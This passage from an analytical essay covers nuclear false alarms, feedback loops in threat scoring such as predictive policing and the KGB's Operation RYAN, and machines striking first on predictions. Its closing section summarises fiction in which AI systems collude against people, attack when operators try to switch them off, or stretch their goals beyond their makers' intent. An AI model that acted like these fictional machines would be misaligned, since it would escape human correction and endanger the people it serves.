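Three days later NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the fault recurred. SAC's screens showed 2,000 missiles, and its crews started their engines again. NORAD had installed a program after the first alarm to catch this error, but the program did not catch it in time. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a review by the GAO, Congress's auditors, counts this as a fifth threat assessment conference. But the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written on the day of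 the alarm, reports that officers contained it below that level. Brown's memo reports the same, so the Senate's count of four is probably right.

One of these alarms reached Brzezinski at home. Robert Gates, later defense secretary, retold Brzezinski's account in his memoirs. Odom rang at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then rang again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced the United States had to hit back. He did not wake his wife, because he assumed everyone would be dead in half an hour. A minute before he meant to call Carter, Odom rang a third time and said other warning systems were detecting nothing.

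The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) dates the call to November 1979, while Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date fits the 3 a.m. timing better. If Gates's second-hand account is accurate, duty officers had rejected the data within minutes, while the man who would have advised the president still believed them. Checking an alarm against a second sensor works only if the result reaches the people who received the alarm as quickly as the alarm did.

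The official verdicts differ because they address different stages of the response. Hart and Goldwater wrote that "in no way" had the country been close to nuclear war. They were asking how near anyone came to launching missiles, and several decisions still stood in the way. GAO was concerned with the reactions before a launch, which had begun. It wrote that the false messages "nearly caused an international crisis", and in 1985 it testified that forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

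Brown told Carter privately that the situation was "very serious". He also worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one. This risk limits how far a country can protect itself by teaching its officers to doubt their screens. NORAD avoided this problem by changing the line check to a plain test message, giving its staff a display of everything they sent out, and, under most conditions, having SAC's duty officer compare NORAD's data with the sensors before alerting crews.

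### Petrov's decision

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning satellite reported an American missile launch. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of the bunker south of Moscow that received the signal. The computers then reported four more launches.

Tensions were higher than in 1980. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and the KGB was collecting and scoring signs of a Western attack. The United States was also openly planning to deploy new missiles in Europe (Forden, Podvig and Postol, *False alarm, nuclear danger*, 2000).

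Petrov later told the *Washington Post* that his team spent 15 seconds in shock. According to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, an alert had already gone automatically to the general staff's headquarters. In less than five minutes he decided, largely on a guess, that the warning was false. He had learned to expect a massive American first strike, so five missiles made no sense. He also knew the satellites were new and had flaws, and the ground radars detected nothing. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflected from high clouds, seen from the satellites' unusual orbits, had looked like rocket flames.

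Stanislav Petrov made a hard judgment well, and he thought that colleagues with purely military training would have reported an attack. But he could not launch anything, so the popular story that he disobeyed orders and saved the world overstates his role. His job was to assess the satellite data and report. Senior commanders and then the country's leaders would have had to act on his report, and they could have waited for the radars. The radars could not see over the horizon, so the lack of a signal proved little in the first minutes, but it would have become decisive before any warhead arrived.

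Analysts disagree about whether a wrong report from Petrov would have led to Soviet retaliation. Podvig counts at least three levels of assessment and decision above Petrov's command centre, and argues that Soviet leaders would have retaliated only after nuclear explosions on their territory. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer who became a leading critic of launch on warning, thought the leaders would have had a couple of minutes to decide and would have chosen to retaliate. He called the incident the closest the United States had come to accidental nuclear war. The National Security Archive notes that Soviet nuclear strategy is largely undocumented, but that launch on warning had become more feasible by the early 1980s as warning systems improved.

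Podvig's view better fits a system in which only a satellite had reported an attack. But his argument shows only that other people had a chance to correct the mistake. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, was gravely ill and deeply distrusted Washington, and nobody knows how he would have responded to a confident report of five missiles.

Petrov's superiors first praised him and then reprimanded him for not filling in the duty log. He said that rewarding him would have meant punishing the people who built the satellites. Officers are less likely to voice doubts if their superiors treat a correct doubt as an embarrassment.

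### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage research rocket from an island off northern Norway to study the northern lights. It climbed to about 1,450 kilometres, far higher than earlier rockets from the site. It looked like a missile from an American submarine on a Russian radar near the Norwegian border. A single missile could be the start of an attack, because a nuclear explosion high above Russia might blind its radars before the main strike.

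Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks before, but the notice had not reached the radar crew. Their alert went up the chain of command and activated the briefcase through which President Boris Yeltsin could authorise a nuclear strike. Yeltsin consulted his military chiefs while the radar followed the rocket. Within minutes its path showed it was heading out to sea, and it came down near Spitsbergen 24 minutes after launch.

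The two-sensor rule was weaker here than in 1983 because Russian satellites watched the American missile fields on land but covered the oceans poorly. Officers could not take the lack of a satellite warning as proof that no submarine had fired. The alarm ended because of the rocket's course, which officers had a few minutes to watch.

The 1995 Norwegian rocket launch is the only publicly known false alarm to have reached a head of state with a nuclear briefcase open. It may have been less dangerous than that suggests. Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used the briefcase for the first time, which suited him because he wanted to look vigilant during a failing war in Chechnya. The Cold War was also over, and one unexplained rocket was weak evidence that the United States had decided to attack. Chatham House, a London policy institute, compares the case with the 1983 one to examine how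 the security environment affects nuclear decisions.

### When each side watches the other's precautions

In all four cases, one side was reacting to its own faulty or misread data. A more dangerous possibility is a loop in which each side reacts to the other. In *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983), the political scientist Paul Bracken described how the American and Soviet warning systems had become a single, tightly coupled system. Each side's satellites and listening posts could detect the other's bombers starting up, submarines leaving port and command aircraft taking off.

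These precautions can look like preparations for an attack. Crews start their engines so that bombers can survive a first strike, but a country about to launch a first strike would do the same. A false alarm can therefore lead one country to take real precautions, which the other country correctly detects. If the other country responds with precautions of its own, the first has real evidence that seems to confirm the false alarm. Bracken compared this with the mobilisations of 1914.

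Blair added that command systems were more fragile than the weapons. A few warheads on the capital and the main headquarters could prevent any organised retaliation, so leaders who feared this had a reason to act before they were certain of an attack. In *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* (1993), he argued that both sides had drifted towards launch on warning for this reason, whatever their official doctrine.

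In 1980, journalists asked Pentagon officials whether an American alert could set off a chain reaction with Soviet duty officers. One official could only hope that the Soviet Union had safeguards as good as America's. No publicly known record shows Soviet forces going on alert in response to the alarms of 1979 and 1980. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the November 1979 alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger", but only after American newspapers had reported it. It is unclear whether his intelligence services had noticed the alarm at the time.

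A better test came in October 1973, when the United States raised the alert level of its forces around the world during the Arab-Israeli war. Soviet leaders were puzzled and angry but decided not to respond in kind, so the alert led to almost no further escalation. That decision does not show that leaders would hold back if their own warning systems also showed incoming missiles. The escalation Bracken describes requires a rival's alert and a false missile warning at the same time, and none of the known cases had both.

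### Safeguards that caused alarms

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used archival research to compare Perrow's theory of normal accidents with the more hopeful high-reliability view. He found that the history of American nuclear forces fitted Perrow's theory better. Some of the most dangerous events he found began with measures meant to make the forces safer.

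During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm that also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring error made the alarm ring the bell ordering nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots believed war had begun. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights.

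Three days later, the operators of a New Jersey radar reported a missile heading for Florida. The Air Force had hurriedly turned the radar towards Cuba for extra warning. The operators had been running a test tape of an attack from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon, and they confused the two.

In January 1968, a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs was circling the warning radar at Thule in Greenland so that, if contact with the station was lost, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it. The bomber caught fire and crashed a few miles away. None of the bombs produced a nuclear explosion, but if one had, it might have cut off contact with the station and looked like the attack the bomber was there to confirm.

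The test data of 1979 and the line check of 1980 belong on the same list. Sagan also argued that defense officials blamed a cheap chip or a careless technician to avoid concluding that the system's design was at fault. That seems somewhat too harsh, since NORAD's repairs after 1980 changed the message design and the procedures as well as the chip. Although none of the incidents he described ended in a nuclear explosion, his evidence is a strong reason not to answer every false alarm by adding another automatic safeguard, because every safeguard can also raise false alarms.

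### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, which Western writers often call "Dead Hand", because it feared losing its leaders. The system entered service in the mid-1980s. If it lost contact with the political and military leadership and its sensors detected nuclear explosions, a small crew in a deep bunker could launch command rockets, which would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the missiles in their silos.

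Perimeter gathers evidence and transmits the launch order automatically. The best evidence that people still make a decision between those steps comes from former Soviet officers, above all Valery Yarynich, who worked on the system and described it to Blair and to the journalist David Hoffman. The officers said that the leaders had to activate the system first and that the crew made the final decision. Designers had considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter was still operational, but Russia has not published how it works today.

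It is unclear whether the system makes war more or less likely. Yarynich argued that it made waiting safer for leaders: if they knew that retaliation would follow even after their deaths, they did not have to launch on an uncertain warning. This is a strong argument because that assurance removes the main pressure to launch on warning. But Blair was uneasy about so much automation with so few people. A crew that has lost all contact and sees reports of nuclear explosions has few ways to check the machine. Some Americans have since proposed a similar system for the United States.

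### Putting a number on the risk

In 2013, Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler published one of the few quantitative estimates of how likely the United States or Russia was to launch missiles in the mistaken belief that it was under attack. Their model uses a fault tree, a diagram of the events that would have to combine to produce a disaster. False alarms occur at random, at an average rate taken from public records, including counts of the conferences held to assess warnings. Each alarm has some chance of passing each stage of review, and leaders have some chance of launching if an alarm reaches them. That chance may depend on whether there is already a crisis.

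The modellers' estimates of the yearly probability ran from roughly 0.02% to 7%, with a middle value near 1%. The range is wide because there are no data for the last steps. None of the four threat assessment conferences led to a missile attack conference, but there would be about a 20% chance of that result even if each had a one-in-three chance of leading to one. Nobody has observed how often a president launches after a false alarm, so the modellers had to assume a range.

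Forty years without an inadvertent war are good evidence against the highest estimate of the risk, 7% a year, but they hardly help distinguish a yearly risk of 1% from one of 0.02%. The chance of getting through 40 years without such a war would be about 5% at a yearly risk of 7%, 67% at 1%, and 99% at 0.02%.

### Did the checks work, or was it luck?

An article on the defence news site Warrior Maven called claims of a near miss in 1980 "greatly exaggerated", partly because no missile attack conference had ever taken place. This is mostly right for the American alarms. Officers looked at the raw data, found nothing, and took no irreversible steps. They had been trained to do this, and the system included a second source they could check.

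Luck played a larger part in the circumstances. The faulty chip did not simulate an attack convincingly, since different screens showed different numbers and missiles that had supposedly landed had hit nothing. The November simulation was much more realistic, but it did not coincide with a superpower confrontation or with real Soviet launches, which were fairly common. On 15 March 1980, the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles in an exercise, and one of them briefly seemed to be heading for the United States. If the chip had failed during those minutes, officers would have found its false numbers harder to dismiss, because their sensors would have been detecting real missiles.

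The checks seem to have stopped the false alarms, but luck seems to have made those alarms easy tests. The checks also had time to work. On 3 June 1980, false missiles appeared on the Pentagon's screens 12 minutes after they had appeared at Strategic Air Command. A missile fired between Islamabad and Delhi would have landed in less time than that.

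## Can a threat score produce the threat it measures?

The missile alarms were false, and so are most alarms about very rare events, even when the detector is accurate. Suppose a security service screens a million people, of whom 100 are planning an attack. Its software flags 99% of the attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It produces 99 correct flags and 9,999 false ones, so only about one flag in a hundred is correct.

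| Attackers per million people | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 100 | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 10 | about 10 | about 10,000 | 0.1% |

The software is equally good in every row, and its seller could truthfully call it 99% accurate. With 100 attackers, it would have to wrongly flag only one innocent person in 10,000, instead of one in 100, for half its flags to be right. Running a second test of the same quality on everyone flagged would have the same effect, since it would leave 98 attackers and about 100 innocent people flagged. This works only if the two tests make unrelated mistakes. The two-sensor rule in missile warning depends on the same condition.

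If the response is automatic, all 10,098 flagged people experience it. A second luggage check would waste some hours. But if armed officers come to the door and 1% of the innocent people run or fight back, that makes about 100 new violent incidents, as many as there were attackers to begin with. The service's records would then show about twice as many correct flags, so the software would look more accurate because of the harm it had caused.

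A score can also raise the number of recorded threats without changing anyone's behaviour, because people find more in the places where they look.

### The officer and the urn

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to suggest where police should patrol. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of coloured balls that represent recorded crimes. A town has one officer and two neighbourhoods, A (red balls) and B (black balls). Each morning the officer draws a ball, patrols the matching neighbourhood, and puts the ball back. If he finds a crime, he adds another ball of the same colour. The neighbourhood with the longer record therefore gets more patrols, and nobody records crime in the neighbourhood he doesn't visit that day.

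Suppose crime is equally common in both neighbourhoods. The mix of colours still settles at a random proportion. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final proportion is equally likely. The officer could end up spending nine days out of ten in A, with records that seem to justify it.

Now suppose he finds a crime on 10% of his visits to A and 11% of his visits to B. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share of the patrols eventually approaches 100%. Their theorem doesn't cover how long this takes, and with rates this close it takes extremely long. Ignoring chance, A's record grows as the 10/11 power of B's. If the two records start equal, B's has to grow 2,048-fold before B gets twice as many patrols as A. The shift is much faster if the crime rates differ more. It is also much faster if the software discards old records, because new finds then don't have to outweigh a growing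 number of old ones.

Ensign and colleagues also ran the model using estimates of drug use in the two parts of Oakland, California, that had the most recorded drug crime. The busier area should have received 56.7% of the patrols. When each ball in the model had a 1% chance of disappearing every day, the busier area was getting almost all the patrols within 1,000 simulated days.

Residents also report crimes, wherever officers are patrolling, which weakens the feedback but doesn't remove it. If residents' reports and officers' finds count equally, the model's formula gives the busier Oakland area about 60% of the patrols, a bias of only three percentage points. Without the reports, the other area would get no patrols at all. The calculation assumes that residents everywhere report crime at its true rate, which they probably don't.

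Ensign and colleagues propose correcting the data by discarding records from each area in proportion to how often police go there. Suppose police go to A on 90 days out of 100 and to B on 10, and find a crime on one visit in ten in either area. They record nine crimes in A and one in B. If they discard 90% of the records from A and 10% of those from B, each area keeps an average of 0.9, which matches their equal crime rates. A police force can do this without changing the prediction software, because the correction only filters the data going in. But the force must keep honest records of where its officers went, and keep sending some of them to the area they visit less.

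### What the police data show

The Oakland figures came from an earlier simulation, in which Lum and Isaac (*To predict and serve?*, 2016) ran the published algorithm of PredPol, one of the largest sellers of crime forecasts, on Oakland's drug-crime records. The algorithm is a version of the Hawkes process in which the events are recorded crimes. A national health survey suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but police had made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two mostly non-white, low-income districts as elsewhere. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents.

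So far the program had only reproduced an imbalance in the records. To test whether it would also amplify one, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would record 20% more crime wherever the program sent them, and added those crimes to the data. The algorithm then became increasingly confident that most crime was in the places it had already targeted. This demonstrates the feedback clearly, but the 20% figure was not measured.

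PredPol's defenders objected that its software did not predict drug crime. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), Lum replied that she and Isaac had chosen drugs because health surveys offer an independent check on police records. That is a good reason, but drug crime is also where one would expect the feedback to be strongest, because police discover most drug offences themselves but learn of most burglaries from victims.

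Los Angeles police tested the algorithm on burglary, car theft and theft from cars between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers in three divisions received a map with 20 small boxes to patrol when they had time. A random draw decided whether the boxes came from the algorithm or from a human analyst, and nobody told the officers which. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) found no significant difference in the ethnicity of the people arrested on algorithm days and analyst days. Officers made roughly twice as many arrests inside the boxes on algorithm days, but those boxes also had more crime, and arrests per crime did not rise in any division.

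The patrols may even have supplied negative feedback. If patrols deter burglars, fewer victims call from the patrolled boxes, and the predicted rate there falls. At the average amount of patrol time, crime fell by 7.4% on algorithm days and 3.5% on analyst days. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, presents the 7.4% as the algorithm's advantage over the analysts, but Brantingham and colleagues say the estimates are too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better.

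Brantingham and Mohler had helped found PredPol, so they had an interest in the result, although the random draw makes it hard to dismiss. The trial's bigger weakness as evidence about feedback is that algorithm days and analyst days alternated and presumably drew on the same crime records. A distortion that built up on algorithm days would have affected the analysts' maps too, so comparing the two would not have revealed it. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a large immediate effect when victims supply the data. Brantingham and colleagues say that pessimism may be warranted if the data are arrests, or crimes that police choose whether to pursue.

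Better evidence has been slow to appear. The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigated PredPol, found few independent reviews of predictive policing software because the companies had not released their raw data.

### Chicago's list

People can react to their own scores. In late 2013, a police commander visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old on Chicago's South Side, to warn him not to commit any more crimes. McDaniel had no record of violence, but he was on the Strategic Subject List, a computer-generated list of people whom the police considered most likely to be involved in gun violence, as shooters or victims.

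McDaniel told The Verge, a technology news site, in 2021 that the police attention had made people in his neighbourhood suspect he was an informer. He believed this was why gunmen had shot him on two occasions. If he was right, the list helped cause the violence it predicted. His account can't establish the gunmen's motives, and they might have shot him anyway.

RAND's evaluation of the pilot, *Predictions Put Into Practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), compared the 426 people on the list with similar people who were not on it. Those on the list were neither more nor less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide. The pilot therefore did not visibly protect them, and McDaniel's experience was probably not typical. But they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Saunders and colleagues suggest some officers may have used the list to find suspects for unsolved cases.

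This would be the same feedback loop as in the example of the officer and the urn, with people in place of neighbourhoods. Police paid closer attention to people with high scores and arrested more of them. Because the list used arrest data, these arrests could also have raised a person's later score, whether or not he was guilty.

The list did have some predictive value. An article republished by the AI Incident Database reports that three of the 405 people murdered in Chicago between March 2013 and March 2014 were on it. The list had 426 people, so their murder rate was nearly 50 times that of the whole city. But even perfect protection for everyone on the list would have prevented less than 1% of the killings. The police department replied that it had since more than doubled the list's accuracy. It stopped using the list in 2019.

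### Operation RYAN

The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, kept a threat score for the United States, which it feared might launch a surprise nuclear attack if it ever became strong enough. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that the US government declassified in 2015, reports that the KGB began using a computer model for this in 1979. The model used 40,000 weighted pieces of data on military, political and economic strength, which about 200 employees kept up to date.

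The model set American power at 100 and scored Soviet power on the same scale. The KGB's experts considered the Soviet Union safe from a first strike at 60, though they preferred 70. They regarded 40 as the critical threshold. By 1984, the score had fallen to 45.

The score measured relative strength and contained no direct evidence of American plans. The danger came from its users' assumption that a sufficiently superior America would attack. They therefore saw a Soviet economy that fell behind as a growing risk of war. The Advisory Board suspected that Soviet leaders found the model convincing partly because most of them had trained as engineers.

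One passage in the review, whose source is redacted, says the Soviet Union would strike first within weeks of the score falling below 40. That would be the clearest case of a score producing a war. But the Board found no sign that the model was tied to military plans, or that the Politburo, the Soviet leadership, had prepared any plans based on it. The Politburo received monthly reports from the model, but it is unclear how much they influenced its thinking.

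The work of KGB officers abroad offers better evidence of feedback. In May 1981, the KGB's chief, Yuri Andropov, told a conference that the new American administration was preparing for war, and made looking for signs of an attack the service's top priority. Historians usually call this Operation RYAN, from the Russian initials for a nuclear missile attack. Moscow asked its officers to watch banks, post offices, slaughterhouses, blood-donor campaigns, and the movement of gold and jewellery on Wall Street. From February 1983, stations in NATO countries had to report every two weeks, even if they had nothing new.

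None of the political officers working on RYAN in London believed an attack was imminent, but they sent alarming reports because Moscow kept asking for them. In March 1984, the station found a story about a cruise missile exercise in a British newspaper and sent it as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". Moscow praised another report, about a local campaign for blood donors, as especially interesting.

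The reports usually reached Moscow without their sources or any context, so headquarters could not easily tell that a warning had come from a newspaper. The Board describes a "self-reinforcing cycle" in which worried leaders asked for more reports, which worried them further. An officer could in principle write every two weeks that he had seen nothing, but nobody in Moscow praised officers for such reports.

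Much of what we know about the London station comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a senior KGB officer there who was secretly working for British intelligence. He was better placed to see how his colleagues wrote their reports than to know what Politburo members believed when they read them.

### Able Archer

RYAN's officers were collecting signs from a NATO that was mostly doing routine work. But in November 1983, six weeks after Stanislav Petrov had judged a satellite warning to be false, some of the conditions existed for the loop Paul Bracken described, in which each side's precautions alarm the other.

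From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO staff held Able Archer, an annual exercise to practice releasing nuclear weapons. That year they used new procedures and simulated each step from normal readiness to general alert. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. Soviet war planners had long assumed that a real attack might start from an exercise like this one.

According to the Board, some Soviet air units suspended all flights except intelligence missions from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. They moved nuclear weapons to the units that would use them and kept crews at 30 minutes' readiness around the clock. Moscow also told its stations in Western Europe to check for signs of an attack.

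The American officers in charge saw evidence that parts of the Soviet forces were moving to an unusual level of alert. They did nothing in response, and by 11 November the Soviet alert was apparently over. The Board thought the officers had chosen correctly, but by instinct, because nobody had told them that Soviet leaders might be afraid. Raising their own alert could have started Bracken's loop.

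Analysts have disagreed ever since about how frightened Moscow was. A CIA analysis from December 1983, published by the National Security Archive, said the Soviets were "playing up" the danger of war and expected no confrontation soon. Two US intelligence estimates in 1984 dismissed the Soviet statements as propaganda. The Board called those judgements overconfident. It had "little doubt" that Able Archer had worried the Soviets, but found the depth of their concern "difficult to gauge".

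The Archive, which fought for 12 years to get the review released, says it shows that the 1983 war scare was real. The historian Simon Miles used records from former Warsaw Pact countries and reached the opposite conclusion in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020). He argued that Soviet officials knew Able Archer was an exercise and that RYAN was still at an early stage in 1983.

The evidence for a general fear of war in these years is fairly strong, because Soviet leaders took burdensome precautions that propaganda didn't require. In 1984, for example, they didn't send military trucks and soldiers to help with the harvest, for the first time since 1968, to preserve the army's readiness. The evidence that they expected an attack that particular week in November is weaker. American intelligence detected no large-scale mobilisation, and the air units' precautions could have been ordinary prudence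 in a tense year. The London officers' reports were misleading whichever side is right.

The fear faded over the following year. The expected attack had not come, and the search had presumably turned up no firm evidence of one. Several of the leaders who had believed most strongly in the threat had died or lost their posts. When a KGB officer from London raised RYAN with a senior friend in Moscow in January 1985, the friend replied with a swear word. It had taken more than three years for the absence of an attack to correct the error.

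### Alerts that skip the reviewer

Officers had to gather and forward RYAN's signs by hand, which slowed the cycle. Software can now act on a score within seconds, as when internet companies like Cloudflare block visitors who seem to be bots. In two American cases from 2025, alerts reached the police without an effective review.

The *Washington Post* reported in May 2025 that a private camera network in New Orleans had for about two years sent automatic alerts to police officers' phones when face-recognition software matched a passer-by to a watchlist. A city ordinance required trained examiners to check such matches first, but the alerts bypassed them. Officers still decided whether to make an arrest, so the response was not fully automated. The police chief suspended the alerts in April 2025. Few people who walk past a camera are wanted by the police, so even a low error rate can produce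 more false matches than correct ones.

On 20 October 2025, gun-detection software at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a 16-year-old who was holding an empty crisp packet. The school system's security staff looked at the image, saw no gun and cancelled the alert. Unaware of the cancellation, the principal contacted the school's police officer, who called for help. Police arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed the boy and searched him. As in Brzezinski's case, somebody had found the mistake before the people responding to the alarm knew about it.

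Nobody was hurt in Baltimore County, but the boy could easily have run or reached into a pocket, and officers who expected a gun might have taken that as an attack. An alert can therefore raise the chance of violence even if the person it flags has no violent intentions.

### When scoring reduces trouble

Provoked incidents multiply if the loop gain, the average number of new incidents each incident causes, is above 1. Suppose each violent incident leads a police force to flag 200 more people, and one flagged person in 400 reacts violently to the police response. The gain is then 0.5, and the incidents die out. If a harsher response makes one person in 150 react violently, the gain is 1.33 and the incidents multiply. The force could therefore stabilize the loop by softening its response, without improving the score.

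Banks check suspicious card payments with the customer. The software holds a payment and sends the customer a text message asking whether it is genuine. Most of the flags may be false, but each takes the customer only a minute to answer. The customer knows whether he made the payment, whatever score the software gave it. If the bank adds his answer to its data, the software can learn from its false alarms. Arrests and KGB reports are much less reliable for correcting a score, because they depend on where the score led people to look.

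Independent outcomes are harder to get when the response works. If a patrol scares off a burglar, the record shows a quiet night, just as it would if there had been no burglar. The same problem made RYAN hard to criticize, since its believers could take another month without war as proof that Soviet vigilance was deterring the Americans.

One solution is to leave a random sample of cases alone and see what happens. A bank can let one suspicious payment in a thousand go through and count how many turn out to be fraudulent. The Los Angeles police did something similar when they used a random draw to choose each day's map. Governments can't use this method for missile warnings, so they have to judge a nuclear threat score almost entirely by the reasoning behind it and its record of false alarms.

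## Would a machine strike first against a threat it only predicts?

Missile warning officers judge whether an attack has already begun. A system that acts on a prediction has a harder task, because the attack has not started and may never happen. Its mistakes are also as hard to find as RYAN's were, because if peace follows a strike, the system's owners can credit the strike.

### Six stories about acting first

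Most people know this danger from fiction. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), the economist and nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling complained that accidental war "should not be left to novelists", but admitted that novelists had been more explicit about it than analysts. The best-known stories differ mainly in what the machine can do by itself and who can overrule it.

| Story | Purpose of the system | What it can do by itself | Who can overrule it |
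|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Sheckley, "Watchbird" (1953) | stop murders | stun anyone who seems about to kill | nobody, once it is flying |
| Philip K. Dick, "The Minority Report" (1956) | stop murders | name a future killer, whom police then arrest | police officials, but not the accused |
| D. F. Jones, *Colossus* (1966) | defend the United States | launch missiles | nobody, by design |
| *WarGames* (1983) | win a nuclear war | launch missiles, once it has the codes | nobody in the silos |
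| *The Terminator* (1984) | defend the United States | control the weapons | nobody |
| *Person of Interest* (2011–2016) | predict violence | one machine names a person, and its rival has people killed | investigators for the first, nobody for the second |

Sheckley's watchbirds are flying machines built to prevent murder, and they learn from experience and share what they learn. They keep widening their definition of murder until they stop surgeons from operating and people from killing animals. Their goal is broad, and each extension of it seems reasonable given the last, so they reach this point without malfunctioning. Their makers respond by building a deadlier machine to hunt them, and it can also learn.

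In Dick's story, three people who can see the future make the predictions. The head of the police unit finds out that they expect him to murder a stranger. Knowing this changes what he is likely to do, so a later prediction can be about what he will do after reading an earlier one. The people he has imprisoned did not get this chance to change their minds, and they cannot appeal because nobody can prove what they would have done.

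At the start of *WarGames*, the military removes crews from its missile silos because too many hesitated during a test. A teenager then unknowingly starts a simulation on the defence computer, and NORAD's screens show it as a Soviet attack, much as the real screens did with test data in 1979. The staff realise that no missiles are coming, but the computer keeps searching for the launch codes because it is still trying to win the game.

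The defence computer Colossus discovers a Soviet counterpart and joins up with it. When their governments cut the connection, the two machines fire missiles to get it back. They are cooperating against people, which is almost the reverse of two rival systems escalating. *The Terminator* says only that a defence network came to see all people as a threat. The 1991 sequel adds that it attacked when its operators tried to switch it off.

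*Person of Interest* is the most useful of the six because its two surveillance machines may predict equally well but respond differently. One outputs a person's identity number without indicating whether that person will be the victim or the attacker, so someone has to investigate, while its rival, Samaritan, sends killers.

The argument that a machine might strike first depends on three of the assumptions in these stories: the machine's goal is broad enough to cover harms that have not happened, the machine has the authority to act, and the target has no effective appeal. If any of these is false, a bad prediction does much less damage. The machine doesn't have to be conscious or hate people, since a program can select a first strike using a few lines of arithmetic.

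### Schelling's model of mutual fear

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational sides could become victims of their own expectations about each other. In his example, a householder with a gun meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot because he fears that the other will, or because he fears that the other is afraid of him. Schelling called this compounding of fears a "multiplier" effect.

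In a simplified model, a side loses *a* if it strikes first, a larger amount *b* if it is struck first, and nothing if there is peace. If it waits and the probability of an attack is *p*, its average loss is *p* × *b*. If it strikes, its loss is certain to be *a*. A side that only wants to minimise its average loss therefore strikes once *p* exceeds *a*/*b*.

With *a* at 80 and *b* at 100, the side strikes only if it is more than 80% sure of an attack. Now suppose more accurate missiles let it destroy most of its rival's weapons on the ground, reducing *a*, its loss from striking first, to 20. The threshold falls to 20%, and if *a* is 5, it falls to 5%. The side will now attack on evidence it would once have ignored, even though it has not become more hostile or more frightened.

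Its rival can work this out too, and has more to fear from a side with a low threshold for striking. Suppose each side sees a 10% chance that the other will attack whatever happens, for example because of a false alarm. Neither knows how much the other would lose by striking first, and each considers losses of 5, 30 and 60 equally likely. Each side still loses 100 if the other strikes first.

A rival with a cost of 5 would already strike, because 10% is above its threshold of 5%. This possibility adds 30 percentage points (a third of the remaining 90%), so each side now puts the chance of an attack at 40%. At that level a rival with a cost of 30 would strike too, which raises the estimate to 70%. That is enough for a rival with a cost of 60 to strike, so both sides now regard an attack as certain. Two computers could go through these steps in far less than a second, without anything new happening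 in the world.

If the lowest possible cost were 15 instead of 5, nobody's threshold would be below 10%, and the fear would stay at 10%. The compounding would also never start if neither side saw any chance of an unprovoked attack, because neither would then have a reason to strike. A small change in weapons, or in what each side believes about the other's weapons, can therefore determine whether peace is stable or the sides rush to attack.

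One remedy, which Schelling and other strategists argued for, is to protect weapons so that they survive an attack, for instance by putting missiles on submarines. The victim of a first strike can then retaliate, which leaves the attacker nearly as badly off as if it had been struck. In the model, this pushes the threshold for striking first toward 100%.

Another remedy is to check whether an attack is coming. Suppose a side is 90% sure of an attack, and would lose 80 by striking first or 100 by being attacked. Its average loss is 80 if it strikes and 90 if it waits. If a second sensor can settle the question for an added loss of 5 and still leave time to strike first, the average loss from checking is 5 + 0.9 × 80, or 77. Checking is then the best choice even for a side that is nearly certain, unless the check takes so long that the attack arrives first.

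The formula includes only the deciding side's losses. Suppose a company loses 1 by isolating a laptop and 100 from a successful break-in. It should then isolate any laptop with more than a 1% chance of being infected, even if nearly all these alarms are false. This is reasonable when the company owns the laptop and can reconnect it. But a watchbird's owner loses nothing when it stuns a surgeon, so *a* and the threshold are both close to zero. An owner who leaves out the harm to the target will get a machine that strikes early, even if no one intends cruelty.

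### Pre-emption and prevention

Pre-emption means acting first against an attack believed to be imminent, while prevention means acting against a threat that might appear in months or years. The usual example of pre-emption is Israel's attack on 5 June 1967, which destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground while Egyptian troops were massed near Israel's border, although historians dispute whether Egypt was about to attack. Israel acted preventively in 1981 when it bombed an Iraqi reactor because it feared that Iraq would eventually use it to make nuclear weapons. Some historians argue that the raid led Saddam Hussein to start a larger, secret weapons programme. The Soviet Perimeter system is neither pre-emptive nor preventive, because it transmits launch orders only after detecting nuclear explosions.

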